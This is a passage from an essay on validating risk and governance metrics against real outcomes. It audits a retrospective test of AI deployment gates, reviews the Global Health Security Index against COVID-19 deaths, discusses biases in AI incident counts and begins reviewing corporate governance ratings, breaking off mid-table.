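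For the metric with 15 free weights, about 95% of shuffled runs would also fit perfectly, so the test would show that the perfect fit is no evidence that the metric works. The test is more informative when combined with leave-one-out accuracy. *A comparative study of discriminating human heart failure etiology* combined the two to check whether gene measurements could distinguish two causes of heart failure. One model using 6,400 genes made 9 leave-one-out errors, compared with a median of 11 over 50 shuffles. The p-value was 0.12, so the result could be due to chance. With the top 50 genes, the model made only 5 errors, again compared with a median of 11, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

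The label-shuffling test can detect a fit to noise, but it can't show whether a real pattern is the one the metric is meant to measure. If scorers rated the failures lower because they knew the outcomes, or if all the non-failures come from medicine, the metric will match the real labels much better than the shuffled ones. The test also needs both failures and non-failures, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

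### Holding cases back and waiting for new ones

Researchers can also set some cases aside at the start and test the metric on them once, after it is finished. The split should resemble how the metric will be used. Ahmad (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking*, predicted whether software builds would fail and tested the predictions on 13,074 builds from 224 projects. The test projects were separate from the training projects, and the test builds came later. Ahmad still warns that the results don't establish real organisational maturity, because predicting build failures well isn't the same as measuring an organisation's capability.

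Holding back test cases from a small set leaves few for building the metric and gives only a rough estimate of its accuracy. With 24 cases, holding back a third leaves 16 for building, and a metric with 15 weights and a cut-off can fit any labelling of 16 cases. If the eight held-back cases include four failures and the metric flags all four, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 47% (the 95% lower limit).

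The held-back cases also lose their value if the researchers test against them repeatedly. A metric no better than a coin flip has a 3.5% chance of classifying at least seven of eight cases correctly. If the researchers try ten unrelated versions of such a metric and keep the best, the chance that it scores that well is 30%.

Testing a metric on cases that arise after its designers freeze it is the best protection against overfitting, because nobody could have fitted the metric to those cases, even unconsciously. If the designers later change a rule, only cases that arise after the change can test the new version in this way. This approach can detect every kind of overfitting discussed so far, but a poor result may also mean that the technology has changed since the freeze. Scorers can also still use hindsight if they score the new cases after learning what happened.

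### What fitting to cases is good for

There are good reasons to build metrics from famous failures. Serious failures are rare and damaging, so it would be strange to ignore their lessons just to keep a test clean. They can suggest indicators that nobody would otherwise think of. Suppose a draft metric gives a high score to a benefits system that wrongly cut off thousands of people. The designers might read the case file and find that claimants had no way to appeal and that none of the indicators covered appeals. They should then add an indicator for appeals.

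A failure to fit can also be more informative than a perfect fit. If two cases have the same answers on all 15 indicators but only one ended badly, no choice of weights can separate them. Either the difference was luck or the metric omits a factor that affected the outcome. Designers can learn this from a handful of cases, without a held-back set or statistics.

The benefits case is a good reason to add an indicator for appeals, but testing whether that indicator predicts anything requires other benefits systems.

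## A worked audit of one retrospective test

Ethical Alpha Audit's *When documented AI failures meet a frozen non-compensatory gate set* (2026) describes a historical replay project that fixed its five pass-or-fail gates before running them on past cases, which guarded against one kind of overfitting. The project also published enough detail for outsiders to audit the rest of the test.

Ethical Alpha Audit is a small project founded by Walter Brown. Its home page, *Platform Launch*, offers audits of health AI using a proprietary methodology that emphasises non-compensatory safety thresholds. The tester therefore has a commercial interest in the result, which is common and no reason to dismiss the test, but is a reason to check it.

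### The design and the results

The project tested whether fixed rules would have stopped 12 AI systems before launch. The cases date from 2014 to 2021 and come from seven sectors. They include Epic's software for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, the algorithm that set A-level grades in the UK in 2020, and Uber's self-driving car. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* similarly tests a scheme on 12 published deployments of clinical AI.

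The project used 64 documents to score each case on 15 features, for a total of 180 values. It ran the gates at four levels of strictness and took its headline figures from the "moderate" level.

All twelve FDA-cleared controls passed the gates. The only failure that also passed was Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which cleared the safety gate by 0.05. Under the compensatory score, that system passed too, along with the flu forecaster and Uber's car.

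| Gate | Failures that did not pass it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safety | 10 |
| Bias | 6 |
| Calibration | 5 |
| Traceability | 5 |
| Depth of evidence | 3 |

The project then ran an ablation test, removing gates to see which verdicts changed. None of the eleven rejected cases passed when any single gate was removed, so each must have failed at least two. Removing safety and calibration together let the flu forecaster and Uber's car pass. Removing evidence and traceability together let Babylon, a health chatbot, pass.

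If removing the evidence and traceability gates was enough to get Babylon approved, it must have passed the other three gates, including safety. The safety gate alone would therefore have caught every rejected case except Babylon and approved all the controls. On these 24 cases, the other four gates together add only one correct verdict.

### What the project froze

An auditor first needs to know which version of the rules the project tested. Ethical Alpha Audit lists a code version and a DOI on Zenodo, a public research archive, so outsiders can check for later changes. It also lists 40 claims with their supporting files and flags its own discrepancies. For example, eight changes would flip the retinopathy verdict according to the manuscript, but seven according to the log.

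These are strengths, but the designer set the rules after the failures were already public. The name of the file containing the gates includes "corrected" and "v1_1", which suggests at least one revision. An auditor would want to know when that revision happened and whether anyone had seen the verdicts by then.

The evidence also changed when an update to eight failure cases upgraded 16 values and removed eight imputed ones. Better evidence is welcome, but frozen rules offer little protection if someone recodes a case after seeing its verdict.

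### The evidence behind the scores

Only 4 of the 64 documents predate deployment, and the other 60 appeared after the incidents. Unless one document covers several cases, at least eight of the twelve cases have no evidence from before deployment. The test therefore can't show what the gates would have done at the time, and it is highly vulnerable to hindsight leakage.

Of the 180 values, the project took 49 directly from a source, derived 68 by rule, imputed 51 (28.3%) and marked 12 as uncertain. The average case has about four directly sourced values and four imputed ones. None of the 40 claims includes a measure of how well two scorers agreed.

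The project tested whether errors in these values would matter by moving them up or down by 0.20, and only the retinopathy verdict changed. This is some reassurance about small errors, but the rejections were always likely to hold. Each rejected case failed at least two gates, so correcting a single value would rarely reverse the verdict. Approvals are much more fragile because one failed gate overturns them. The listed checks cover the twelve failures, including the one that was approved, but not the twelve approved controls.

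A scorer who knows that a system failed may also lower many of its values at once, so hindsight can't be treated as a small random error.

### How much twelve cases can establish

The sample would be small even if the evidence were perfect. An exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson method) gives the range of true rates compatible with a result, allowing up to a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

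For the controls, the lower limit is the specificity c at which twelve correct approvals out of twelve would happen 2.5% of the time:

c¹² = 0.025, so c = 0.735.

The interval for specificity is therefore 74% to 100%. For sensitivity, the lower limit is the value s at which the gates would catch eleven or more failures 2.5% of the time:

s¹² + 12 × s¹¹ × (1 − s) = 0.025, so s = 0.615.

The upper limit is the sensitivity, s, at which they would catch eleven or fewer of the twelve 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − s¹² = 0.025 gives s = 0.998. Sensitivity could be anywhere from about 62% to 99.8%.

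If 1% of deployments fail and the gates have a specificity of 74%, they would reject about 2,600 harmless deployments for every 92 failures they block, so only about 3% of rejections would be correct.

The 1% is only an example, but medical AI has a real figure to put beside it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. The table uses both rates and keeps sensitivity at 92%:

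| True specificity | Correct rejections, 1% base rate | Correct rejections, 6.3% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 74% (lower limit with 12 controls) | 3% | 19% |
| 88% (lower limit with 30 controls) | 7% | 35% |
| 99% | 48% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a 1% base rate, the project's results are consistent with the rule's rejections being nearly all wrong or all correct.

These intervals also assume that the project drew its cases at random, but it describes them as a convenience sample. In medicine, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that studies which recruit patients and controls separately tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a review of 184 studies in which such designs overstated accuracy about threefold, as measured by the odds ratio (the odds of a flag among the sick divided by the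 odds among the healthy). A test that appears to have 90% sensitivity and specificity has an odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. A third of that is 27, which corresponds to about 84% for both.

### The controls

The controls have a second problem besides their number. The project treats FDA clearance as a sign that a device didn't fail, but the recall figures show that some cleared devices do. If the project had picked twelve devices at random from those Lee and colleagues studied, there would be a 54% chance that at least one had been recalled. With thirty, the chance would be 86%. A recall doesn't always mean that governance failed, but the project would at least need to check for recalls.

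Every control passed the evidence and bias gates, which is also surprising. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public files of 903 devices. Only 56% reported a clinical performance study, and only 16% reported one with separate information on men and women. If the project had chosen twelve of these devices at random, the chance that all twelve reported a clinical study would be about 1 in 1,000.

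The project may have chosen devices with unusually good files, or the scoring may have given credit for something else, such as the clearance itself. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing product rather than a prospective test of clinical benefit. If clearance counted as evidence, it would both label a device a non-failure and help it pass. This is close to what Pavlou and colleagues call incorporation bias, where the test and the standard used to judge it overlap.

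Because the controls are all medical and the failures come from seven sectors, the fairest available comparison is within medicine. The published results include at least four medical failures: Epic's sepsis software, an Optum algorithm for allocating care, Babylon, and Google's retinopathy system. The gates rejected three of those four, so the exact interval for sensitivity runs from 19% to 99%.

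### Was the missed case a failure?

The retinopathy system may not belong among the failures. It was probably included because of a study of eleven clinics in Thailand, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses, and found that the image quality the system required was hard to achieve in clinics with limited resources.

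Its diagnoses were good, though. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested it on 7,651 Thai patients in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The algorithm detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, at about the same specificity. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample from about 600,000 screenings and found 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe disease. Google helped fund the Thai study, and several of its employees co-wrote the Indian one.

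The problem with photographs was also real. In the Indian sample, the system couldn't grade 21% of the images, compared with 13% for human graders. Whether the deployment counts as a failure depends on how failure is defined. If the project reclassified the deployment as a non-failure, the results would become 11 out of 11 and 13 out of 13 without any change to the gates.

### Gates against a weighted score

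The project's main argument is for gates over compensatory scoring. But the two methods disagreed on only two cases, and both would favour the gates 25% of the time if each disagreement were a coin toss.

Raising the pass mark from 0.50 to 0.57 would also have rejected both the flu forecaster, which scored 0.5675, and Uber's car, which scored 0.5125. Knowing whether the gates are better or just stricter would require counting how many controls the weighted score rejects at 0.57.

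The project made a fairer comparison in a simulation, Ethical Alpha Audit's *How often do “reasonable” scoring rules approve unsafe clinical AI?* (2026). It simulated 1,000 clinical tools, about 210 of them unsafe. One weighted score had a cut-off that approved the same number of tools as the gates. In the main model, the gates approved no unsafe tools, while that score approved some.

In the simulation, the gates also blocked most of the safe tools. They approved only about 285 tools, all of them safe, and blocked roughly 505 of the 790 safe ones. That is a specificity of 36%, compared with 100% in the replay. A more lenient weighted score approved about 630 tools, of which 9 were unsafe, so the gates kept out 9 more unsafe tools and about 330 more safe ones. A hospital might accept that trade if an unsafe tool could kill patients. The thresholds may differ between the two papers, and the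 simulation's settings are illustrative, so the 36% isn't an estimate for real devices, but a rule of this kind can block most safe tools.

### The 91-case extension

The project also ran the gates on 61 failures and 30 FDA-authorised devices and got every case right. The 61 appear to be the original 12 plus 49 new ones. If so, they should include the retinopathy system, which the gates wrongly approved in the smaller test at the same "moderate" level. Either its coding changed or it dropped out of the set, and an auditor would need to know which. A released results file with 20 failures and 12 controls also contains no misses. Ethical Alpha Audit warns readers not to mix these layers of results, which is good advice but doesn't explain why the retinopathy error is absent from the larger test.

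The evidence for the 49 added failures is weaker than for the original twelve cases, with the project's confidence in their values averaging about 0.38 against 0.59. They also failed more gates, averaging 4.0 each compared with 2.6 for the eleven original rejections. The added systems may have been worse, but thin documentation could also have produced this gap by lowering their scores. In that case, the gates may partly be separating well-documented devices from poorly documented failures.

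The safety gate rejected all 49 failures in the extension and ten in the original set. Used alone, it would have rejected 59 of the 61 failures and approved all 30 controls. The extension therefore provides very little evidence about whether the other four gates are needed. If scorers based low safety values on reports of the harm, the safety gate also partly repeated the outcome it was supposed to predict.

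If the perfect result comes from the encoding and the logic of the gates, which is the project's own explanation, the larger set adds less evidence than its size suggests. Ethical Alpha Audit (2026), an overview of the research programme, calls the replay the "tier-1 empirical anchor", while Ethical Alpha Audit's *From governance principles to conjunctive deployment rules* (2026) calls it "preliminary convergent evidence". The second description fits the test much better.

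### A redesign

Researchers should draw failures and non-failures from the same list to find out whether the gates would have stopped systems that later failed. Medicine already has such a list. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall by August 2024. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those whose files didn't include this information.

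A metric that flags every device without a reported clinical study would flag 30 of the 43 recalled devices and 368 of the other 860, which gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 57%. About 7.5% of its flags would be correct. A five-gate rule should do clearly better than this one-question benchmark.

Scoring all 903 devices on 15 features would take a long time, but a sample would be enough. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that ordinary case-control studies can't show what share of positive results are correct, because nobody knows the size of the population they sample from. A nested design solves this by sampling from a complete list. The researchers could score all 43 recalled devices and a random one in five of the other 860, which is 172 devices.

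Suppose the gates reject 30 of the 43 and 34 of the 172. Each of those 34 represents five devices, so the full list would contain about 170 false alarms, and 30 of about 200 rejections (15%) would be correct. The exact interval for sensitivity would still be wide, roughly 54% to 83%, but it would come from real devices with a known base rate.

The researchers should deposit the gates, thresholds and rule for missing values before scoring begins. Two blinded scorers should then score each device using only what the FDA published when it cleared that device. The researchers should compare the five gates with the safety gate alone, and with a weighted score that rejects the same number of devices that had no recalls.

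This would test the gates only in medicine. For other sectors, researchers could draw failures at random from an existing collection. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) used 283 failures from 2012 to 2021, filtered from a register of more than 800 cases. Each failure drawn would need comparison cases from its own sector and period. If the five gates did no better than the safety gate alone in either test, there would be little reason to make developers pass the other four.

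## Choosing the outcome the score is tested against

The five gates' sensitivity is either 92% or 100%, depending on whether Google's retinopathy system counts as a failure. The Global Health Security Index has the same problem on a much larger scale. Many studies have compared its scores with how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some found that better-prepared countries did worse, some that they did better, and some that preparedness made no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured the outcome.

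The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. It uses 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The COVID-19 pandemic began within months, so the scores were set before anyone knew the outcome.

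### The first verdicts

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared the index with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. In a model that included age, each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with 10% more deaths, and the index was not significantly associated with deaths.

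They also looked at how quickly countries found their first case. By February 20, 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. Once they left out Nepal, an outlier, the expected number of infected air passengers from China explained about 63% of the variation in timing, and the index added very little. A country can't detect a virus that hasn't arrived, so an early first case may be due more to air travel than to good laboratories.

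Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries for longer. These countries are close together and have roughly similar age structures, which makes their death rates easier to compare. The index scores stayed the same throughout, but their correlation with reported deaths per person reversed:

| Deaths counted up to | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
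| July 2020 | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest COVID-19 death rates in July 2020, but a year later they were among the five with the highest. Several researchers whose data ended in the first summer concluded that preparedness was useless or harmful.

### Correcting for reporting and age

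Worldwide comparisons also make well-prepared countries look worse, for two reasons. Countries with good health systems count more of their deaths, and they tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19.

In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues estimate that high-income countries reported 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan African countries 9%. The following example applies those shares to two invented countries. If either country does as well as a reference country, the virus kills 20 of every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 of every 100,000 older people there. People aged 65 or over make up 20% of the first country's population and 4% of the second's.

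| Per 100,000 people | Rich, older country | Poor, younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 122 | 11 |
| True deaths | 162 | 118 |
| Deaths expected from age | 216 | 59 |
| True deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 2.0 |

The rich country did eleven times worse on reported deaths and about 1.4 times worse with complete counts, but more than twice as well after the age adjustment.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied both corrections to 183 countries. They first replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times. The correlation with the index was 0.11 and not statistically significant. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had with US death rates at each age, and the correlation became −0.39.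 The association remained after they adjusted for income.

The 2024 study shows the effect of each correction separately. This table gives the difference in death rates that went with a 10% higher index score, after adjusting for income:

| Death rate | After 100 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | +3% | +9% |
| Estimated total | −7% | −1% |
| Estimated total, adjusted for age | −16% | −10% |

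Only the −16% is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the direction of change is the same in both columns.

This apparent support for the index depends on whose estimate of excess deaths the researchers use. Both studies relied mainly on the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the 2023 analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, the link disappeared. They note that those two models rely more heavily on reported deaths, which could bring back the original bias. But the evidence that well-prepared countries count more of their deaths also depends on the choice of estimate, since the 2024 study linked the ratio of excess to reported deaths to the index only when it used the institute's estimates.

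Many countries lack complete death records, so modellers have to estimate the missing data. If they use facts about health systems that also raise a country's index score, they build part of the correlation into the data. A validator would need to check this before choosing between the three sources. It also matters that Christopher Isaac, a co-author of both studies, works for NTI, although the researchers published the unfavourable result.

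Testing the 2021 edition of the GHS Index on deaths in 2020 and 2021 risks hindsight leakage. More than a year into the pandemic, the index's developers studied which factors were associated with excess deaths, then added variables to that edition. Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition for their main analysis but got nearly identical results with the 2019 edition, so leakage probably doesn't explain their finding.

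### Exposure and wealth

A country's death rate also depends on how much of the virus reaches it, and when. Markovic, Salom and colleagues studied the severity of the first wave in 85 countries in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022). An older population was by far the strongest predictor of severe outcomes, and an earlier start to the epidemic also mattered. Countries with high GHSI scores tended to have older populations and earlier epidemics.

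Islands are the clearest example of a difference in exposure. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises their 2025 study, which used the 2019 scores and analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other places. Islands averaged 59 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, and their index scores were not associated with how many deaths they had. Outside the islands, higher scores went with fewer deaths, even after controlling for income and corruption. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer.

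The likely reason is that islands could close their borders. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) supports this. It identifies five places with an explicit policy of keeping the virus out or eliminating it, and on average they had slightly fewer deaths than in normal times. However, the split also leaves the index's second-ranked country, the United Kingdom, out of the favourable result, because Boyd and colleagues count it as an island.

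Wealth is harder to separate from preparedness. In Goldschmidt's 20 countries, the 140-question index correlated with excess deaths by July 2021 about as strongly (−0.69) as income per person did (−0.71).

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was not clear afterwards. When the researchers separated advanced from emerging economies, the link weakened and was no longer significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging ones 47, so the combined analysis partly compared rich countries with poorer ones.

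That doesn't prove the index has no predictive value beyond wealth. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect. A correlation must reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant with 59 countries, but about 0.36 with 30. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, because it required complete monthly death records. I think higher-scoring countries outside the islands probably did somewhat better given their age structure, but nobody has convincingly shown how much of this was due to preparedness.

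### Can a metric fail to predict and still be useful?

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue that poor predictions aren't grounds for rejecting a preparedness index. They point to problems with the data, such as uneven reporting, and say that a single death count can't capture success, because a country may do well early and badly later, or save lives while causing great social harm.

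They mainly argue that preparedness indices measure capacity, such as laboratories and emergency plans. Capacity is necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because a country also needs leaders who use it and people who trust those leaders. In their view, an index can still help a government find and fill gaps.

This defence is reasonable, but it has testable implications. If capacity is necessary, some high-scoring countries may do badly, but hardly any low-scoring countries should do well. Yet some islands kept cases low despite weak health security. Stoto and colleagues could reply that capacity becomes necessary only once the virus is spreading. That seems right to me, but it means any test of the index has to account for exposure to the virus.

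A second way to test the defence is to use outcomes that the capacity affects more directly. Good laboratories should at least help a country find infections. Ledesma and colleagues estimate that countries with moderate-to-high laboratory capacity detected about twice as large a share of infections as countries with none, after adjusting for income. But the index's indicator for real-time surveillance was not associated with the share detected. On this evidence, gaps in laboratory capacity are worth filling, but the surveillance indicator needs to be re-examined.

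The defence also suits some metrics better than others. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) notes that the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation was designed to help countries plan, not to compare them. The Global Health Security Index was designed to compare countries and was published as a ranking. When the favourable 2023 study came out, NTI announced in *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* that the pandemic "clearly was less deadly" in high-ranking countries. If the index's supporters count good correlations as evidence for it and blame bad ones on politics, no outcome could count against it.

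A score that predicts deaths may also be less useful for holding governments to account. The "risk environment" category, which includes government effectiveness and public confidence, had the strongest link to deaths, and it was the only category whose link held with all three sources of excess-death data. Yet Stoto and colleagues say that countries can't hold each other accountable for good leadership or trust in institutions. They also describe this category's effect as if the other five were held constant, but Ledesma and colleagues tested each category in a separate regression, so we don't know how much it adds to the others.

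The same defence works for AI metrics when someone uses a safety framework's score to suggest improvements, but not when a regulator uses the score to decide which deployments to stop, because that decision relies on a prediction.

### Settling the outcome before the test

In the earlier example of a regulator with a metric for software that screens job applications, the researchers need to say, when they register their method, exactly what they will count as the outcome and which result would support the metric.

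It is easy to overlook the need to state, before testing, whether higher scores should go with more or less of the outcome. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed 20 studies and expected well-prepared countries to have fewer confirmed cases, because they would control the virus better. But good testing also produces more confirmed cases. Of the 13 studies that compared scores with confirmed cases, eight found no link, three found that higher scores went with fewer cases, and two found that higher scores went with more. Without a direction fixed beforehand, a supporter of the index could claim either kind of link as a success.

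For the screening software, "number of complaints" has the same fault, because a company with a good complaints process will receive more complaints. A better outcome might be the share of qualified applicants that the software wrongly rejects. The researchers could ask trained recruiters to recheck 200 random applications from each employer without seeing the software's decision. Like excess deaths, this measure doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem and attributing it to the right cause.

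If the researchers have to rely on reports, they need to estimate how many harms go unreported. They can do this by comparing two lists. Say an employer reports 12 wrongful rejections, and a separate search of tribunal records finds 10, of which 6 are on the employer's list. The employer seems to report about 60% of cases, so the true total is around 20. This works only if the lists are independent. If serious cases are more likely to appear on both, the estimated total will be too low.

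Employers also differ in exposure. One that screens a million people will make more mistakes than one that screens a thousand, so the researchers should divide the number of mistakes by the number of applications. They may also need to separate employers whose software makes the final decision from those where a person reviews every rejection.

The researchers should also choose the time window before testing the score. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested two preparedness indices on US states in three periods of 2020. In the first period, higher scores on both indices were associated with higher reported death rates. In the second, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality. No other associations were significant. A researcher free to choose the period and the measure of deaths could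 therefore have linked higher preparedness scores to more deaths, to fewer deaths, or to neither.

Finally, they should list the confounders, other factors that could affect both the score and the outcome. For the screening software, these might include company size, the type of job and the number of applicants per vacancy. As with matching cases, they shouldn't adjust for the ways good governance prevents harm, such as restrictions on what the software can decide. They should also test how well a simpler measure, such as company size alone, predicts the outcome, as Goldschmidt did with income.

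With five outcomes, three time windows and two data sources, researchers could run 30 different tests. Leaving these choices open therefore risks the same overfitting as adjusting the metric itself.

### Outcomes for AI metrics

Incident counts are the obvious outcome for AI metrics, and they have the same bias as reported COVID-19 deaths. A company that monitors its systems carefully will find more problems, and an honest one will report more of what it finds. Incident collections can also combine harms, near misses and lawsuits, which mean very different things. Here is an invented example:

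| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of its AI system | 10 million | 2 million |
| True harms | 20 | 20 |
| Harms reported | 12 | 4 |
| Near misses reported | 30 | 0 |
| Lawsuits | 3 | 1 |
| Total in the incident index | 45 | 5 |
| True harms per million uses | 2 | 10 |

Firm A has nine times as many incidents in the index, but its system is five times safer per use. Most of its entries are near misses, which it caught before anyone was hurt. The lawsuits may also be about harms already counted in the index.

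Excluding near misses and lawsuits, then dividing by usage, would rank the firms correctly, with 1.2 reported harms per million uses for Firm A and 2 for Firm B. The measured gap would still be much smaller than the real one, because Firm A reports 60% of its harms and Firm B only 20%.

Usage is also changing fast enough to affect comparisons over time. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. If incidents doubled in a year when spending quadrupled, incidents per dollar would halve. Spending is only a rough measure of usage, though, because prices also change. Trout and colleagues plot a ratio of incidents to usage for frontier AI and discuss biases in both the incident and usage figures.

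No single alternative avoids all of these problems:

| Outcome | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | One definition for every company | Careful companies find and report more |
| Audit findings | Auditors also examine companies with no known incidents | Auditors may check the same documents as the metric |
| Enforcement actions | Officials have investigated the facts | They are slow, and depend on whom officials investigate |
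| Lawsuits and insurance claims | Someone has documented a loss | Many victims can't sue, and many losses aren't insured |
| Rechecks of random decisions | Nobody has to notice the harm first | They are expensive and can miss rare disasters |

Mandatory reports work best for severe harms, such as deaths, because these are harder to overlook or hide. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Keeping the two separate would let companies share near misses without damaging their record, and would give validators a cleaner count of serious harms. The anonymous reports couldn't be used to test company scores, but they could suggest new indicators.

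Audit findings can bring back incorporation bias. If the metric and the auditor both check for a monitoring plan, their results will agree even if monitoring prevents nothing. Validators should use only findings about how the system behaves, such as its error rate on cases the auditor selected.

Testing against enforcement actions can be even more misleading if regulators use the metric to decide whom to inspect. Suppose 20% of companies break the rules, and the rate is the same among low and high scorers. A regulator inspects half of the low-scoring companies and a tenth of the high-scoring ones, and finds every violation at the companies it inspects. It will take action against 10% of low scorers and 2% of high scorers. Low scorers will appear five times as likely to break the rules, although both groups break them at the same rate. Inspecting some companies at random would reveal the mistake.

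Every outcome has some bias, so validators should use at least two that are biased in opposite directions. Incident reports tend to make well-governed companies look worse, while audits and enforcement can make the metric look better than it is. If high-scoring companies have fewer severe incidents per use despite reporting a larger share of them, and do better in random inspections, reporting bias can't explain the result. If the metric predicts only audit findings, it may just be predicting what auditors read.

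## Testing whether scores predict what happens next

Once a validator has chosen an outcome, a forward test can show whether scores fixed today are associated with that outcome later. The closest precedent for AI companies is the commercial rating of corporate governance. Since the early 2000s, rating firms have scored public companies on factors such as board independence, executive pay and takeover defences.

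### Ratings that would have caught Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom followed in 2002. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest rater, later said its ratings could have helped investors avoid the losses. The Corporate Library said it had identified both boards as "likely to encounter problems well BEFORE those firms imploded".

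ISS also reported more than 4,000 tests of the links between governance and 16 measures of risk and performance. The resulting score combined about 64 variables, weighted by their correlation with risk and past performance. With that many tests and variables, the score was almost guaranteed to fit past data well.

*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested whether ratings from four firms predicted five outcomes over roughly the next two years. It used the ratings available on December 31, 2005 from ISS (5,059 companies), The Corporate Library (1,906), GovernanceMetrics International, or GMI (1,565), and Audit Integrity (6,714), which relied mostly on accounting data. The outcomes were restatements (corrections to published accounts), class-action lawsuits, return on assets, market value relative to assets, and share returns adjusted for risk.

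The scores preceded the outcomes, but the researchers chose their method after the outcomes had happened, so this was only partly a forward test. Some of the restatements also corrected accounts from 2004, so some apparent predictions may have been detections of errors that already existed.

The ISS and GMI ratings had a correlation of 0.48, but the other five pairs of ratings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. *Who's watching the watchdogs?* (Bandler and Burke, 2008) reports that Pfizer got a perfect 100 from ISS but a D from The Corporate Library, and that Lockheed Martin got 9.5 out of 10 from GMI but an F from The Corporate Library. One of the four raters could still have been right, so the ratings also need to be checked against outcomes.

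### What the ratings predicted

The table shows how the odds of a restatement or lawsuit changed when a company's rating was one standard deviation better. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant. The last column adjusts for company size, industry and the behaviour of the share price.

| Rating | Restatement | Lawsuit | Lawsuit, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | −27% | −32% | −33% |
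| GMI | −34% | (−12%) | −27% |
| The Corporate Library | (+2%) | −18% | (−14%) |
| ISS | (−3%) | +46% | (+1%) |

Companies that ISS rated highly were more likely to face a lawsuit. The link disappeared after the adjustment, probably because large companies attract more lawsuits and tend to have the formal practices that ISS rewarded. ISS did a little better among the 1,523 companies that all four firms rated, where those with higher scores had fewer restatements.

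Audit Integrity had the best record. About 3.6% of companies faced a lawsuit, and a rating one standard deviation better corresponded to a rate of roughly 2.4%. The same difference in rating corresponded to a return on assets 2.6 percentage points higher, or 0.5 points after accounting for the previous year's return. The rating's link with share returns came mostly from the worst-rated tenth of companies, which fell short of their expected return by 0.86% a month. But of the ratings tested, Audit Integrity's depended the least on boards and takeover defences, so its success is weak evidence that governance predicts trouble.

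Statistical significance doesn't show how useful a rating is, so Daines and colleagues also tried sorting companies. They predicted restatements at 1,489 companies, 108 of which had one, first from ordinary characteristics such as size and debt, then with GMI's rating added. They flagged any company with a predicted risk above 10%:

| | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct | Share of restatements flagged |
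|---|---|---|---|---|
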